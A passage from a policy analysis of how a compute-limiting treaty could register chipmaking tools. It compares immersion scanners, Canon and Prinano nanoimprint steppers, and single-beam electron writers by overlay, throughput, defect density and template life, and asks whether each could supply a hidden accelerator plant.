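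Patel and colleagues judge that NXT:1980 scanners are fully capable of making 7 nm-class logic chips, and probably finer ones if someone subsidises the low throughput and yield. When they wrote, in September 2025, China could still import these machines, even for some SMIC plants. McGuire, a former US official, told Congress in *Protecting the Foundation* (2025) that China bought about 90 immersion scanners from ASML in 2024, up from 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022. Fedasiuk and Torres believe most of the 90 are NXT:1980-class machines.

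This is good evidence that scanners outside the 1.50 nm line are accurate enough, but it does not show which machine made which chip. SMIC's first 7 nm chips predate the line, and China could buy some more accurate immersion scanners before the Dutch controls took effect. Huawei's accelerators are also an imperfect test because many contain dies from its TSMC stockpile, which Patel and colleagues expected to run out by mid-2026. Since then Huawei should have depended much more on Chinese plants. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) says repeated exposure on older scanners lets Huawei produce its Ascend AI chips, at higher cost and lower yield.

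Patel and colleagues conservatively put SMIC's capacity for 7 nm and finer chips at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025. At that rate, the yardstick output of 320 wafers would take SMIC about five hours. Its yields are poor, though. Fedasiuk and Torres cite yields as low as 20% for its 5 nm process, and costs 40–50% above TSMC's. At a 20% yield, the yardstick output would take 800 wafers, or 13 hours of production.

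A single scanner would be enough for a hidden plant. Suppose it patterned every layer of a 7 nm-class chip in 116 passes, with four exposures for each of 12 critical layers and one for each of the other 68. At 275 wafer-layers per hour, the low end of Fedasiuk and Torres's range for the NXT:1980 class, it could complete about 16,600 wafers in a year of 7,000 operating hours. That is enough for about 520,000 H100-size processors at 50% yield or 210,000 at 20%. These chips would be slower than H100s, but the output of one machine just outside the 1.50 nm line would still exceed the yardstick many times over.

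The controls have had some effect as export controls. McGuire told Congress that China could not yet make logic chips finer than 7 nm at scale, and that its best plants were three generations behind the world's leaders, up from two in 2019. He attributes this to all the equipment controls together, including the ban on EUV scanners, so the overlay line's share of the effect is unclear.

### Rules based on what a tool can produce

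Fedasiuk and Torres want Congress to require what they call capability-based controls. They argue that the present system depends too much on the chip generation or use that a buyer declares. A plant can buy a scanner for 28 nm chips and then use it for 7 nm chips. They want regulators to set thresholds for measurable properties instead, such as wavelength, aperture, overlay and immersion. Officials would then judge fewer applications one by one and would no longer need to prove what a buyer knew or intended.

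The American rule already uses some measure of all these properties. The proposal would mainly change the treatment of machines between 1.50 and 2.40 nm, for which the buyer's identity still matters. Fedasiuk and Torres combine it with a presumption that the United States will deny exports of such scanners to anyone in China, but they leave the thresholds to regulators. McGuire is more specific and suggests either applying the lighter entry to the whole of China or controlling every tool that can process 300 mm wafers, since advanced plants use no other size. The second option needs no overlay figure, but it would also cover equipment for chips as old as the 90 nm generation.

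Fedasiuk and Torres concede that China could buy restricted components separately and assemble scanners itself. They would extend the controls to important components, though they consider whole machines the first priority because assembling one is much harder than buying one.

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that stricter limits would be self-defeating because they would push Chinese rivals to develop their own tools faster, according to Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026). Dassen was responding to the MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in April 2026 that would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing chipmaking tools in China. After that, the United States would apply its own controls to their machines. The Dutch government shares Dassen's concern and prefers to decide licences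 case by case, as IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports. It also rejects any attempt by Washington to set Dutch export rules.

ASML has an interest in making this argument, since China provides about a third of its revenue, but the argument has some support. Huawei has set up a toolmaker, SiCarrier, to copy foreign equipment, and Patel and colleagues report that SiCarrier recently raised $2.8 billion. But McGuire estimates that a plant with only Chinese equipment could probably make chips no more advanced than 90 nm. Starting from there, China might still need many years to produce a 7 nm-capable scanner, even if development sped up.

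The objection is much weaker against registration. If a Chinese plant can buy a Dutch scanner by declaring it, the plant has little reason to wait for a worse domestic one. A government planning a secret plant would still prefer a machine that no foreign supplier knew about, so a registry would have to include domestic toolmakers from the start.

Service records could help keep such a registry accurate. Immersion scanners need specialised maintenance about every six months, and ASML often does this work on site in China, according to the American Enterprise Institute. IO+ estimates that yields would deteriorate after 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance. The MATCH Act would use this dependence to disable the more than 300 ASML machines in China, but its critics reply that Chinese firms could take the scanners apart and copy them. A treaty body could instead ask for the service records,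 which would show where each machine was and whether it was still running, at least while its owner relied on the original maker for maintenance.

### Older generations of accelerator

The American line is meant to keep Chinese chips behind American ones, so it can succeed even while Chinese output grows. McGuire estimated that China's best AI chips had 20% of the processing power of the best American ones in late 2025, and expected Huawei's to fall to 4% of Nvidia's by the end of 2027. Such a gap is little help to a treaty that limits computing in absolute terms, because training a banned model on old chips would still break it.

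Comparing three generations of Nvidia accelerators gives a rough estimate of how much computing power a violator would lose by making older chips. Their main dies are almost the same size, between 814 and 826 mm², so a wafer holds about the same number of each. The table compares their peak 16-bit speeds under the starting assumptions of 50% yield, 20 layers and 7,000 hours.

| Accelerator | Process | Peak speed (trillion operations a second) | Chips to match 10,000 H100s | Wafers | Wafer-layers per hour |
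|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 5 nm class | 989 | 10,000 | 320 | 0.9 |
| A100 | 7 nm class | 312 | 31,700 | 1,000 | 2.9 |
| V100 | 16 nm class | 125 | 79,100 | 2,500 | 7.2 |

Going back one generation triples the number of wafers needed, and going back two multiplies it by eight. These figures probably overstate the penalty, because the older chips also have older designs. Grunewald and Phenicie roughly separate the gains from smaller features from those due to better architecture. Their split implies that a modern design would need about 1.7 times as many wafers on a 7 nm process as on a 5 nm one, and about 2.5 times as many on a 16 nm process. Older processes also tend to have better yields.

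The disadvantages of using old chips appear mostly after they leave the plant. At their rated power, the A100s in the table would draw 1.8 times as much electricity as the H100s they replace, and the V100s 3.4 times as much. A data center that needed 10 megawatts with H100s would need 18 with A100s or 34 with V100s, which would make it easier to find from the air. The violator would also need more high-bandwidth memory, about 160,000 stacks for the A100s or 320,000 for the V100s, compared with 50,000 for the H100s. These burdens make a very old process unattractive, but a state with plenty of electricity and several sites might accept them.

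Even 7.2 is a trivial load for an immersion scanner that handles 275 wafer-layers per hour, so the overlay limit determines which scanners a treaty would cover. If 2 nm of the tolerance for each exposure is again set aside for other errors, making 14 nm-class chips requires a scanner with a single-machine overlay of about 4 nm, and making 7 nm-class chips requires about 2 nm. The 1.50 nm line is stricter than either, and a scanner outside both American bands could still make 14 nm-class chips. If a treaty's drafters considered 16 nm-class accelerators dangerous, they would need to set the overlay limit near 4 nm, which would also require registering many older scanners that make ordinary chips for cars and appliances.

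## Nanoimprint steppers: Canon's FPA-1200NZ2C and Prinano's PL-SR

The overlay limits for immersion scanners are based on using several exposures for each of the finest layers. A nanoimprint stepper can form such a layer in one step, so it can make the same chip with looser overlay. Defects are a bigger problem, because its template touches the resist on every chip. Canon of Japan put its FPA-1200NZ2C stepper on sale in October 2023. Prinano, a Hangzhou company also known as Pulin, delivered its first comparable machine, the PL-SR, in August 2025. Canon has published measurements of speed, overlay and defects for a decade, but Prinano seems to have published none.

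### The imprint cycle

Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin conceived Canon's process, and a spin-out, Molecular Imprints, developed it until Canon bought the chip side of the business in 2014. *Nanoimprint lithography steppers for volume fabrication of leading-edge semiconductor integrated circuits* (Sreenivasan, 2017) describes the cycle step by step. Sreenivasan worked for both the university and Canon's Texas subsidiary, so he knew the machine well but was not a neutral judge of it. A 300 mm wafer has about 100 fields, counting the partial ones at its edge. At 20 wafers an hour, the stepper has about 1.5 seconds for each field.

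The stepper first deposits resist on the field through inkjet nozzles. It lays down 10,000 to 100,000 drops, each about a trillionth of a litre, and places more where the template has more grooves to fill. One pass takes a third of a second, according to Koch and Patel's *Nanoimprint Lithography* (SemiAnalysis, 2025). The drops start to evaporate at once, so the stepper must cover them quickly with the template. Missing or misplaced drops leave voids, and surplus resist can spill into the next field.

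The stage then carries the field under the template. Gas pressure bows the template by 10 to 15 micrometres so its centre touches first and pushes the air outwards. As the template flattens, the drops merge and capillary action draws the liquid into the grooves. A film of resist, typically 13 to 25 nm thick, remains between the template and the wafer.

Filling limits the speed. Filling and alignment happen at the same time and take about 1.1 of the 1.5 seconds. In *A review of nanoimprint lithography for high-volume semiconductor device manufacturing*, Resnick and Choi (2017) shortened the filling time in steps and found that the number of unfilled spots stayed level down to 1.0 second. Large alignment marks filled most slowly, so Canon's engineers divided them into small segments.

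Alignment determines the overlay. Gratings on the template and the wafer together form a moiré pattern, which microscopes view through the template to detect errors of less than 1 nm. The stage corrects shifts and rotation, while 16 actuators squeeze the template's edges to correct its size and shape. The microscopes cover only the corners of the field, so engineers measure more complicated distortions on earlier wafers, and a laser then heats selected parts of each field to cancel them.

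Ultraviolet light hardens the resist in as little as 0.1 seconds, and the stepper then peels the template away in about another 0.1 seconds. Peeling can tear lines or knock them over, particularly tall, thin ones, so Canon's process keeps features no taller than about 2.5 times their width. Coatings also make the resist stick much more strongly to the wafer than to the template.

A hard particle does the most lasting damage because it can dent the template if it is thicker than the resist film. Canon's engineers reduced the number of particles with filters, air curtains and moving parts that never rub together. By 2017 they had cut the count to 0.0008 particles per wafer, or one every 1,250 wafers.

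A violator could not remove most defects by running the stepper slowly. At the yardstick speed of 0.9 wafer-layers per hour, a single station could spend 40 seconds on each field, but surface tension holds the liquid at the template's edge for only a few seconds before it may spread. Also, incomplete filling caused only 0.8% of the defects in a 25-wafer run by Resnick and Choi.

### Published results

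The first results came from a pilot machine. Iwamoto, Iwanaga and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoimprint system development and status for high-volume semiconductor manufacturing*, reported more than 10 wafer-layers per hour for each imprint station and overlay better than 5 nm. Canon then combined four stations in one machine. Hamaya, Seki and colleagues (2018), in *High volume semiconductor manufacturing using nanoimprint lithography*, reached 90 wafer-layers per hour with a four-station machine by dispensing resist for several fields at a time.

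Their overlay was 3.4 nm in a mix-and-match test, in which the imprinted layer has to line up with a layer made by another machine. For imprint tools, the other machine is usually an immersion scanner, since a plant would probably use both. When the same imprint tool made both layers, the error was 2.1 nm. This figure is not quite comparable with a scanner's single-machine overlay, because the wafer has to leave the imprint tool for etching between layers, which can add errors, while a scanner can expose both patterns in the same resist. Resnick and Choi subtracted simple linear errors from their own single-machine figure of 2.2 nm, which lowers it.

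Canon's current specification, *FPA-1200NZ2C*, lists overlay of 4 nm or better and lines as narrow as 14 nm. It does not specify whether the overlay is single-machine or mix-and-match, and it gives no throughput, defect density or template life. *深圳光芯片公司接收国产纳米压印设备* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), gives a lower single-machine overlay of 1.8 nm but omits the test conditions.

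Estimates of template life differ by a factor of about 60. Hamaya and colleagues used one template for 125 lots of wafers, or 3,125 wafers at the usual 25 per lot. A press article copied into the forum thread *Semi-OT* gives a life of 2,000 wafers and a Canon target of 8,500. Koch and Patel write that customers who tried the tool got about 50 wafers per template.

| Year | Source | Wafer-layers per hour | Overlay (nm) | Defects per cm² | Template life (wafers) | Basis |
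|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Iwamoto and colleagues | Over 10 per station | Under 5 | – | – | Pilot machine |
| 2017 | Resnick and Choi | 17 per station | 4.0 mix-and-match, 2.2 single-machine | 1.1 | 325 | Test patterns for speed and overlay |
| 2017 | Sreenivasan | 80 per cluster | 4 mix-and-match, 2.1 single-machine | 1.1 | Over 1,000 (forecast) | Inspected wafers, not working chips |
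| 2018 | Hamaya and colleagues | 90 per cluster | 3.4 mix-and-match, 2.1 single-machine | – | 3,125 | Test pattern of contact holes for template life |
| After September 2024 | *Semi-OT* | 80 per cluster | – | – | 2,000 | Canon's statements |
| 2025 | Koch and Patel | 25 per station, 100 per cluster | Under 4 | – | About 50 | Customers' trials for template life |
| 2026 | 虎嗅网 | – | 1.8 single-machine | – | – | Conditions not given |
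| Current | Canon | – | 4 or better | – | – | Maker's specification |

Almost none of these figures come from working chips. Resnick and Choi corrected one type of distortion on a real device wafer to within 1.3 nm, but they measured only the position of marks. The main electrical evidence comes from the memory maker Toshiba, which imprinted long, winding wires 26 nm wide between 2008 and 2012 and tested whether they conducted properly. By 2012, more than 90% of the 10-metre wires passed.

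A 10-metre wire of that width, with the gap beside it, covers only about half a square millimetre, so a 90% yield is possible even with about 20 killer defects per cm². The process has improved since then, but Sreenivasan wrote in 2017 that no later electrical results had appeared.

### Speed and overlay against the yardstick

Ninety wafer-layers per hour is 100 times the yardstick speed and about what a plant would need to make one million accelerators a year. A single station of the 2015 pilot machine ran at 11 times the yardstick speed. Any throughput threshold low enough to matter for a hidden plant would therefore cover Canon's stepper, whether the treaty rated single stations or whole clusters.

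The margin on overlay is smaller. The densest wiring of a 7 nm-class chip has an overlay tolerance of about 4 nm, and an imprint tool that prints the layer in one step can use all of it. Setting aside 2 nm for warped wafers and other errors, the same allowance as for the scanners, leaves √(4² − 2²), or about 3.5 nm, for the tool itself. The same calculation gives 2.2 nm for a 5 nm-class chip and 6.1 nm for a 14 nm-class chip.

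Canon's 3.4 nm mix-and-match result just meets the 7 nm-class requirement, and its 2.1 nm single-machine result just meets the 5 nm-class one. A tool that only achieved the specified 4 nm would be limited to roughly the 14 nm class. The measurements come from test wafers, so these margins are too small to establish that the tool can make 7 nm-class or 5 nm-class chips. But a treaty would need separate overlay limits for scanners and imprint tools, because a 2 nm limit, which is about right for scanners that make 7 nm-class chips, would miss an imprint tool at 3.4 nm that might make them too.

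Koch and Patel are more pessimistic and describe the overlay as about four times too large. With a 4 nm specification, that implies a target near 1 nm, which a leading chipmaker would want for its newest products, though a violator could settle for an older generation. Memory makers' needs fall between 1 and 4 nm. Shudo, Torii and colleagues (2024), in *Nanoimprint performance improvements for high volume semiconductor device manufacturing*, put the requirement for future DRAM (a computer's working memory) with a 14 nm half-pitch at 2.1 to 2.8 nm.

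Printing in one step may not be possible for the finest chips. Koch and Patel report that Canon's customers see a need to split patterns with lines below 20 nm, because the template's lines are too rough. The lines in the densest wiring of a 7 nm-class chip are about 20 nm wide, right at that limit. If a 5 nm-class chip needed split patterns, its overlay requirement would tighten again.

### Accelerators at the best published defect density

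Sreenivasan reports about 1.1 defects per cm² for each imprinted layer at 80 wafer-layers per hour. Memory chips can tolerate between 1 and 10 defects per cm², because they contain spare cells that replace faulty ones. He puts the limit for logic chips such as processors at 0.01 per cm².

Suppose first that every counted defect is fatal. One imprinted layer then puts an average of nine fatal defects on each H100-size chip, and the exponential yield formula gives one working chip in 7,700. A cluster that imprinted only this layer could process 630,000 wafers a year. Even if every other manufacturing step were perfect, those wafers would yield only about 5,100 working accelerators, half the yardstick output. With 20 imprinted layers, the chance of a working chip would be about 1 in 10⁷⁸.

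Some defects are not fatal because they fall in empty areas or deform a line only slightly. The table shows how the yield of an H100-size chip depends on the share of defects that are fatal, excluding losses from all other steps.

| Share of defects that are fatal | 1 imprinted layer | 5 imprinted layers | 20 imprinted layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.013% | Practically zero | Practically zero |
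| 1 in 10 | 41% | 1.1% | Practically zero |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 64% | 17% |
| 1 in 260 | 97% | 84% | 50% |

The published results do not give the share of flaws that are fatal. One in 260 seems too optimistic, because the inspection machines look for flaws about the size of the circuit's own features. If the share is higher, a plant could still use the tool for one or two difficult layers and make the rest with scanners. But such a plant would already own the scanners, and the imprint tool would mainly save it some repeated exposures.

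According to SPIE's *Nanoimprint lithography coming into its own*, Toshihiro Ifuku of Canon told a 2024 conference that most of the defects in the company's evaluation were already on the wafers when they arrived. Resnick and Choi's 25-wafer run gives this some support, since 61% of its defects came from the layer below. But even if the same share of the 1.1 defects per cm² came from elsewhere, the remaining 0.43 per cm² would still limit the yield for one layer to 3% if all were fatal. A chipmaker also has to deal with the defects on incoming wafers.

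If every defect were fatal, the defect density would have to fall by a factor of about 260 to allow a 50% yield with 20 imprinted layers. That would be a large improvement but not an unprecedented one. By 2015 Canon had reduced defects more than a hundredfold and the number of particles inside the machine about ten-thousandfold. If a treaty exempted imprint tools because of their current defect rates, its parties would have to recheck those rates every few years.

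A design with many spare parts might avoid the problem sooner. Twenty layers with 1.1 defects per cm² each would leave about 10,000 defects on a wafer-size chip like Cerebras's, which has some 70,000 spare cores. The chip would also need spare wiring and power lines, but the defect count alone does not rule out the design.

### Template flaws and template life

The cost models that Sreenivasan cites allow up to five repeating flaws per cm² on a worn template, or about 43 in one exposure field. A memory maker can work around them, but an H100-size chip takes up nearly the whole field, so every chip would have nearly all of the same 43 flaws.

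Because the flaws repeat, the manufacturer can locate them exactly. It could reject templates with flaws in vital circuits and keep those whose flaws fall in replaceable cores. It could also put four small chips in each field instead of one large one, so that a single fatal flaw would spoil only a quarter of the output.

Koch and Patel consider template life the most serious obstacle to replacing EUV scanners. Nanometre-scale features break off as the template stamps one field after another, and the fragments become new particles. The mask in an optical scanner lasts well over 100,000 wafers. At 25 wafers an hour, a template that lasts 50 wafers would wear out in two hours. Inspecting its replacement takes about as long, so every four-station cluster would need four inspection machines. Equipping one modern plant would take roughly the world's annual production of these inspection machines.

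Their estimate and Canon's 2,000 wafers may partly reflect different standards. A template's life ends when it has more flaws than the user will accept, and a flash-memory maker accepts many more than a processor maker. Canon's particle counts also leave out some causes of damage, such as wear to the template's features. In one set of airflow experiments, Resnick and Choi counted only particles of 80 nm or more, although a resist film less than 25 nm thick gives no protection against smaller ones. In 2017 the particle count implied a life of more than 1,000 wafers, but the longest life they could report was 325 wafers.

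This dispute matters much less for a small hidden plant than for a commercial one. The yardstick output takes about 320 wafers at 50% yield. If each template lasted for 50 wafers, the plant would need seven for each of 20 layers, or 140 a year. Inspecting them all would occupy one machine for about 280 hours. If each lasted for 2,000 wafers, 20 templates would be enough. A plant making one million accelerators would need around 12,700 templates at the shorter life and 320 at the longer one. So short template life makes mass production impractical but would not stop production on the yardstick scale, provided the plant could solve its defect problem and reach 50% yield.

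The plant would still need a source of templates. A manufacturer writes a master with an electron-beam mask writer, which takes at least eight hours, and then copies it with a special imprint machine. Sreenivasan expects one master to supply more than 100 copies. Dai Nippon Printing, a Japanese mask maker, was Canon's only partner for stepper templates in the decade to 2017. It plans to mass-produce templates for 1.4 nm-class logic chips in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Japan's DNP targets 2027 mass production of 1.4nm nanoimprint templates*. A registry limited to tools that pattern wafers would miss the copying machine, because it patterns quartz templates.

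### Canon's replies to the other objections

Koch and Patel also criticize the alignment system. ASML's scanners measure one wafer while exposing another, so they have time to read about ten times as many marks. Canon's stepper has one stage per station and reads only the marks at the corners of each field. The marks are also too large, taking up space that could hold circuits. Koch and Patel think Canon could fix these faults, though it might have to redesign the machine.

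SPIE's *Nanoimprint lithography hopes to make an impact* reports that Canon engineer Byung Jin Choi called overlay the more challenging problem and said the company was aiming for well below 2 nm. Canon engineers have also acknowledged that contact between template and wafer creates problems unique to nanoimprint. 虎嗅网 reports that Canon now uses AI to check a whole wafer for defects in one hour instead of 80, and that the share of defects missed fell from 3% to 0.7%. This would help a plant notice a damaged template sooner, but would not make the template last longer.

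The customers' statements carry more weight than either side's. Kioxia and Micron, two memory makers, have tried the tool and would benefit from a cheap alternative to EUV. Koch and Patel quote the two companies' conference talks from the previous two years, including the remark that "defects are the biggest weakness for nanoimprint". Micron's Tomohiro Iwaki was more positive in 2024, saying that the overlay already met the general requirements for the tightest DRAM patterns, but that defect levels still needed checking and the templates' short life could make them expensive.

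Koch and Patel also called nanoimprint the wrong bet, and noted that Canon had no other technology planned beyond scanners that use 248 nm light. But in November 2026 Canon announced its first new 193 nm scanner in 24 years, according to 辛 (2026), *时隔24年，佳能再次推出ArF干式半导体光刻机新产品*. The new machine does not use immersion, so it cannot print the finest layers, and Canon still offers nanoimprint. A profile of Canon in the Japanese business magazine FACTA, *絶対王者ASMLの牙城を崩すキヤノン* (2026), still describes nanoimprint as the test of the company's future growth in chip equipment.

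### Who has received Canon's tools

Memory makers were the first users. Toshiba began investigating the process before 2012, and the Korean company SK Hynix later joined its development. Canon installed a four-station FPA-1200NZ2C in a memory plant in 2017, six years before the commercial launch. According to 虎嗅网, SK Hynix has since obtained a stepper for flash memory testing and development.

Canon's first official sale came only in 2024, when it shipped the stepper on 26 September to the Texas Institute for Electronics for research and prototypes (Canon, 2024). The institute is a consortium supported by the University of Texas at Austin, and its members include chip companies, state and local governments, and research institutions. *Canon finds first customer for nanoimprint tool* (Van Gerven, 2024) reports that Canon hoped to sell 10 to 20 units a year within three to five years.

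None of these users is known to make processors in volume with the tool. Because there are so few machines and only one maker, a treaty body could probably use Canon's sales records to list all of its steppers in a few days. This would be harder if the body waited until Canon sold 20 a year, especially if buyers resold older machines.

The Texas machine also shows a problem with judging a tool by its use. A stepper used for prototypes has the same speed and overlay as one used for production. An exemption for research would therefore leave a machine unregistered even though its owner could later move it to a production plant.

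### Prinano's PL-SR

Prinano's first PL-SR passed its acceptance test on 1 August 2025 and went to a Chinese maker of specialised chips that Prinano did not name. EEFocus' *比肩光刻机* (2025) reports that the machine had completed initial development tests for memory chips, microdisplays, advanced packaging and silicon photonics (chips that handle light signals). The list does not include processors.

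Like Canon's tool, the PL-SR jets resist and imprints one field after another. Its published specifications mostly describe the shape of the imprint:

- **Resist film:** less than 10 nm thick on average, varying by less than 2 nm. Canon's film is typically 13 to 25 nm thick.
- **Height of features:** more than seven times their width, against about 2.5 times for Canon's process.
- **Line width:** below 10 nm, according to TrendForce's *China’s Prinano Delivers First Homegrown Nanoimprint Lithography Machine, Challenging Canon* (2025), against 14 nm for Canon.

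These figures look better than Canon's, but they are little help in judging whether the machine could make accelerators. A thinner film makes etching easier but also lets smaller particles damage the template. Tall features suit some optical devices but are more likely to break during separation. TrendForce cites a Chinese report that the PL-SR's line width does not make it suitable for 5 nm-class processors, and that flash memory, which has simpler patterns, would be a better use.

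The figures a registry would want for the PL-SR are missing. Van Gerven (2025), in *China’s Prinano delivers first domestic nanoimprint litho tool*, notes that its overlay and throughput remain unclear. Prinano does not seem to have published a defect density or template life either. The best clue to the overlay is a DigiTimes report, copied on SemiWiki, that Prinano aims to bring its alignment precision below 10 nm and eventually close to 1 nm. That suggests the machine had not achieved 10 nm in August 2025. Overlay is usually worse than alignment because it also includes distortion within the field. If its alignment was still above 10 nm, the PL-SR would have missed even the 9 nm overlay tolerance of a 28 nm-class chip.

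In June 2026 Prinano said that a different machine, the PL-AS, had produced photonic chips on 8-inch wafers with Shenzhen Litra Technology at about a tenth of the usual cost (Liu 2026, *Chinese start-up says its nanoimprint tech can produce optical chips without DUV*). 虎嗅网 adds that Litra took delivery of a machine to use in production. Photonic chips usually have fewer than ten layers, sometimes only three or four, so small overlay errors matter less. The PL-AS is therefore evidence that imprint can work in a Chinese factory, but weak evidence that it can make accelerators. Digital Today's *China produces photonic chip wafers without ASML equipment* notes that Prinano gave no yield, throughput or schedule for mass production.

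### Applying a threshold without published figures

Suppose a treaty required registration of imprint tools that pattern at least 0.3 wafer-layers per hour with an overlay of 3.5 nm or better. Canon's stepper easily meets the speed threshold. It also meets the overlay threshold at the 3.4 nm that Hamaya and colleagues measured, but might not at the 4 nm in its specification. The PL-SR has no published figure for either threshold. If the treaty body had to prove that a tool qualified, Prinano's customer could leave the PL-SR off the registry simply because Prinano had not published the figures.

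An inspector could fairly easily get the missing speed figure for the PL-SR. At 0.3 wafer-layers per hour, a wafer with 100 fields takes two minutes per imprint, including all other delays. A stopwatch would be enough to show whether the PL-SR was faster, and a stepper built for commercial production almost certainly would be.

Overlay takes more work to test because the inspector would have to watch the tool imprint one layer, have the wafer etched, watch the tool imprint a second layer and then measure the offset at many points. The plant would need suitable templates and a measuring machine. An owner who wanted to avoid registration could run the tool badly, for example by leaving some corrections switched off. The test could therefore prove that a tool met the threshold, but not that it was incapable of doing so.

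The treaty could treat any missing figure as if it met the threshold. The owner of a PL-SR would then have to register it or show, in a supervised test on a reference job, that it fell short. Makers would have a reason to publish their figures, and an honest owner would lose little, since registration is only a declaration. The rule could be justified even for a tool whose overlay is probably worse than 10 nm, because overlay can improve. Canon went from just under 5 nm to 3.4 nm in three years, partly by adding laser heating to its machines. An exemption based on one test would therefore need an expiry date or a duty to report upgrades.

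Line width alone can mislead. Both makers publish it, but it would rank the PL-SR above Canon's stepper, although the PL-SR's overlay is probably much worse. Overlay alone can mislead too. Canon's new scanner with 248 nm light, the FPA-6400ES6a, has an overlay of 4.0 nm and processes 400 wafers an hour, according to 辛 (2026), in *佳能发售KrF半导体光刻机“FPA-6400ES6a”*. It matches the imprint tool's specified overlay and is more than four times as fast as a cluster, but it cannot print nearly such fine lines.

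A presumption of this kind also needs a clear definition of an imprint tool. Canon (2026) plans to sell a machine in 2027 that uses its nanoimprint expertise to smooth the surface of wafers. The machine forms no circuit pattern, so its owner would have no line width or overlay to declare. A rule that counted missing figures against the owner could put this machine on the registry unless the definition required an imprint tool to form a circuit pattern.

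## Single-beam electron writers: fine lines at very low speed

In August 2025, the same month Prinano delivered its imprint stepper, Hangzhou officials announced another locally built machine, Zhejiang University's "Xizhi". It uses a single electron beam to draw lines about 8 nm wide, far finer than an immersion scanner can print, and Chinese media presented it as a way around American export controls. But a single beam covers a wafer very slowly, so a plant relying on such writers would need dozens of them to reach the yardstick output under generous assumptions, and thousands under less generous ones.

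### What Xizhi's makers have disclosed

Hangzhou Municipal Government's *China unveils first homegrown electron beam lithography machine* (2025) gives an accelerating voltage of 100 kilovolts, a line width of 8 nm and an "accuracy" of 0.6 nm. China Daily repeats these figures, but this is weak confirmation because both accounts rely on the university's own team. Neither account gives the beam current, overlay or throughput. The team was still testing the machine when it went on sale, and TrendForce's *China Unveiled its First Commercial Electron Beam Lithography Machine* (2025) adds that a customer had already tried it. The machine is intended for quantum-chip researchers and others who change their designs often.

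The 8 nm figure is believable because other writers reached it years ago. The Japanese maker JEOL measured 8.0 nm lines when it installed a writer at the University of Waterloo in Canada (*Site Acceptance Test Results*, 2016). NNCI, a network of American university laboratories, lists a JEOL machine at Cornell that writes 6 nm features.

Xizhi's 0.6 nm figure probably describes how finely the machine measures or steers position, rather than its overlay. An overlay of 0.6 nm would be more than twice as good as the 1.50 nm threshold requires. JEOL's *JBX-A9 Series Electron Beam Lithography System* lists a stage positioning resolution of 0.15 nm but an overlay of ±9 nm for the same machine. Tsinghua University's specification for a 100-kilovolt writer requires positioning better than 1 nm but accepts overlay errors of up to 15 nm.

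| Writer | Finest line (nm) | Overlay (nm) | Highest beam current (nA) | Largest wafer (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xizhi | 8 | – | – | – |
| JEOL JBX-A9 | 8 or less | ±9 | 400 | 300 |
| Raith EBPG Plus | Below 5 | 5 or better | 350 | 200 |

The JBX-A9 is the best stand-in for Xizhi in a calculation, because JEOL publishes its current and overlay and the machine accepts 300 mm wafers. Like an imprint tool, an electron writer forms a dense layer in one step and can use the whole overlay tolerance. That tolerance is about 9 nm for a 28 nm-class chip, so even at that class the JBX-A9 has no margin for warped wafers. The EBPG Plus, from the German company Raith, could meet the 14 nm-class requirement. Neither machine meets the 4 nm that a 7 nm-class chip needs.

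### Writing time

A writer's minimum time per layer is *dose × written area ÷ beam current*. As an illustration, a dose of 100 microcoulombs per square centimetre (µC/cm²) and a pattern covering 30% of a 300 mm wafer, or 212 of its 707 cm², require about 21,200 microcoulombs. A current of one nanoampere (nA) supplies a thousandth of a microcoulomb per second, so the layer takes 21.2 million seconds, or 245 days. At 100 nA it takes 59 hours, and at the JBX-A9's maximum of 400 nA about 15 hours.

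These times cover only the writing itself, but the machine also has to move the wafer and correct for drift. Tsinghua's specification allows the beam to drift by up to 30 nm in an hour, more than the width of a fine circuit line, so the writer would have to stop often and find its alignment marks again. The specification also requires an electron source that lasts at least 6,000 hours, and writing one layer at 1 nA would take nearly that long.

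An operator could save some time by skipping the incomplete chips at the wafer's edge, which would cut the area to be written by about a quarter. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Technological Evolution and Future Development Trends of Electron Beam Lithography*, describe a technique that writes only the outlines of shapes and then peels away the unwanted resist, which can reduce the exposed area by five orders of magnitude. The technique suits large shapes but would save little on a circuit line only a few beam widths across, because such a line is nearly all outline.

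### Why more current does not solve the problem

A higher current pushes the electrons apart, which widens the spot. It also spreads out their energies, as Guo and colleagues explain, so the lenses cannot bring them all to the same focus. The University of Minnesota's *Spot Size Guide* gives theoretical spot sizes for the university's own writer of about 5 nm at 1 nA, 9 nm at 10 nA and 40 nm at 100 nA. A 40 nm spot cannot draw the densest wiring of a 7 nm-class chip, which has lines about 20 nm wide, so the 59-hour layer would have to be much coarser. Reducing the current below 1 nA doesn't help, because the spot stays at about 5 nm.

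Raith advertises newer electron optics that keep the beam small even at high currents. If the improvement is large, writers could use more current than the Minnesota figures suggest, but the company's description does not give the spot size at any specific current.

The speed at which the electronics can steer the beam also limits how fast a layer can be written. A writer fills each shape with overlapping spots, and the Minnesota guide recommends making the smallest feature at least four or five steps wide. For a 20 nm line, that means steps of 5 nm or less. At 5 nm, the 212 cm² of pattern contains about 850 trillion steps. The JBX-A9 can make at most 200 million steps a second, so the layer takes at least 49 days. A current of 5 nA is enough to expose the resist at that pace, and any more would overexpose it. Doubling the step to 10 nm would cut the time to 12 days, but each line would then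 be only two steps wide.

Some blur also arises after the beam leaves the machine, because electrons scatter in the resist and bounce back from the wafer beneath, partly exposing areas that should stay blank. Software compensates by adjusting the dose from place to place, but Guo and colleagues put the remaining error at 5–15% in practice.

### Why a more sensitive resist makes rougher edges

A resist that needs a tenth of the dose would cut the writing time at 1 nA from 245 days to 25. But fewer electrons would form the pattern, and because they arrive at random, the dose would vary more from place to place. At 100 µC/cm², about six electrons land on each square nanometre, or 2,500 on a square 20 nm across. The typical random variation is the square root of that number, 50 electrons, or 2%. With a tenth of the dose, the square receives 250 electrons and the variation rises to 6%. For an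 8 nm square, it rises from 5% to 16%. This variation moves the edge of a line inwards where too few electrons land and outwards where too many do.

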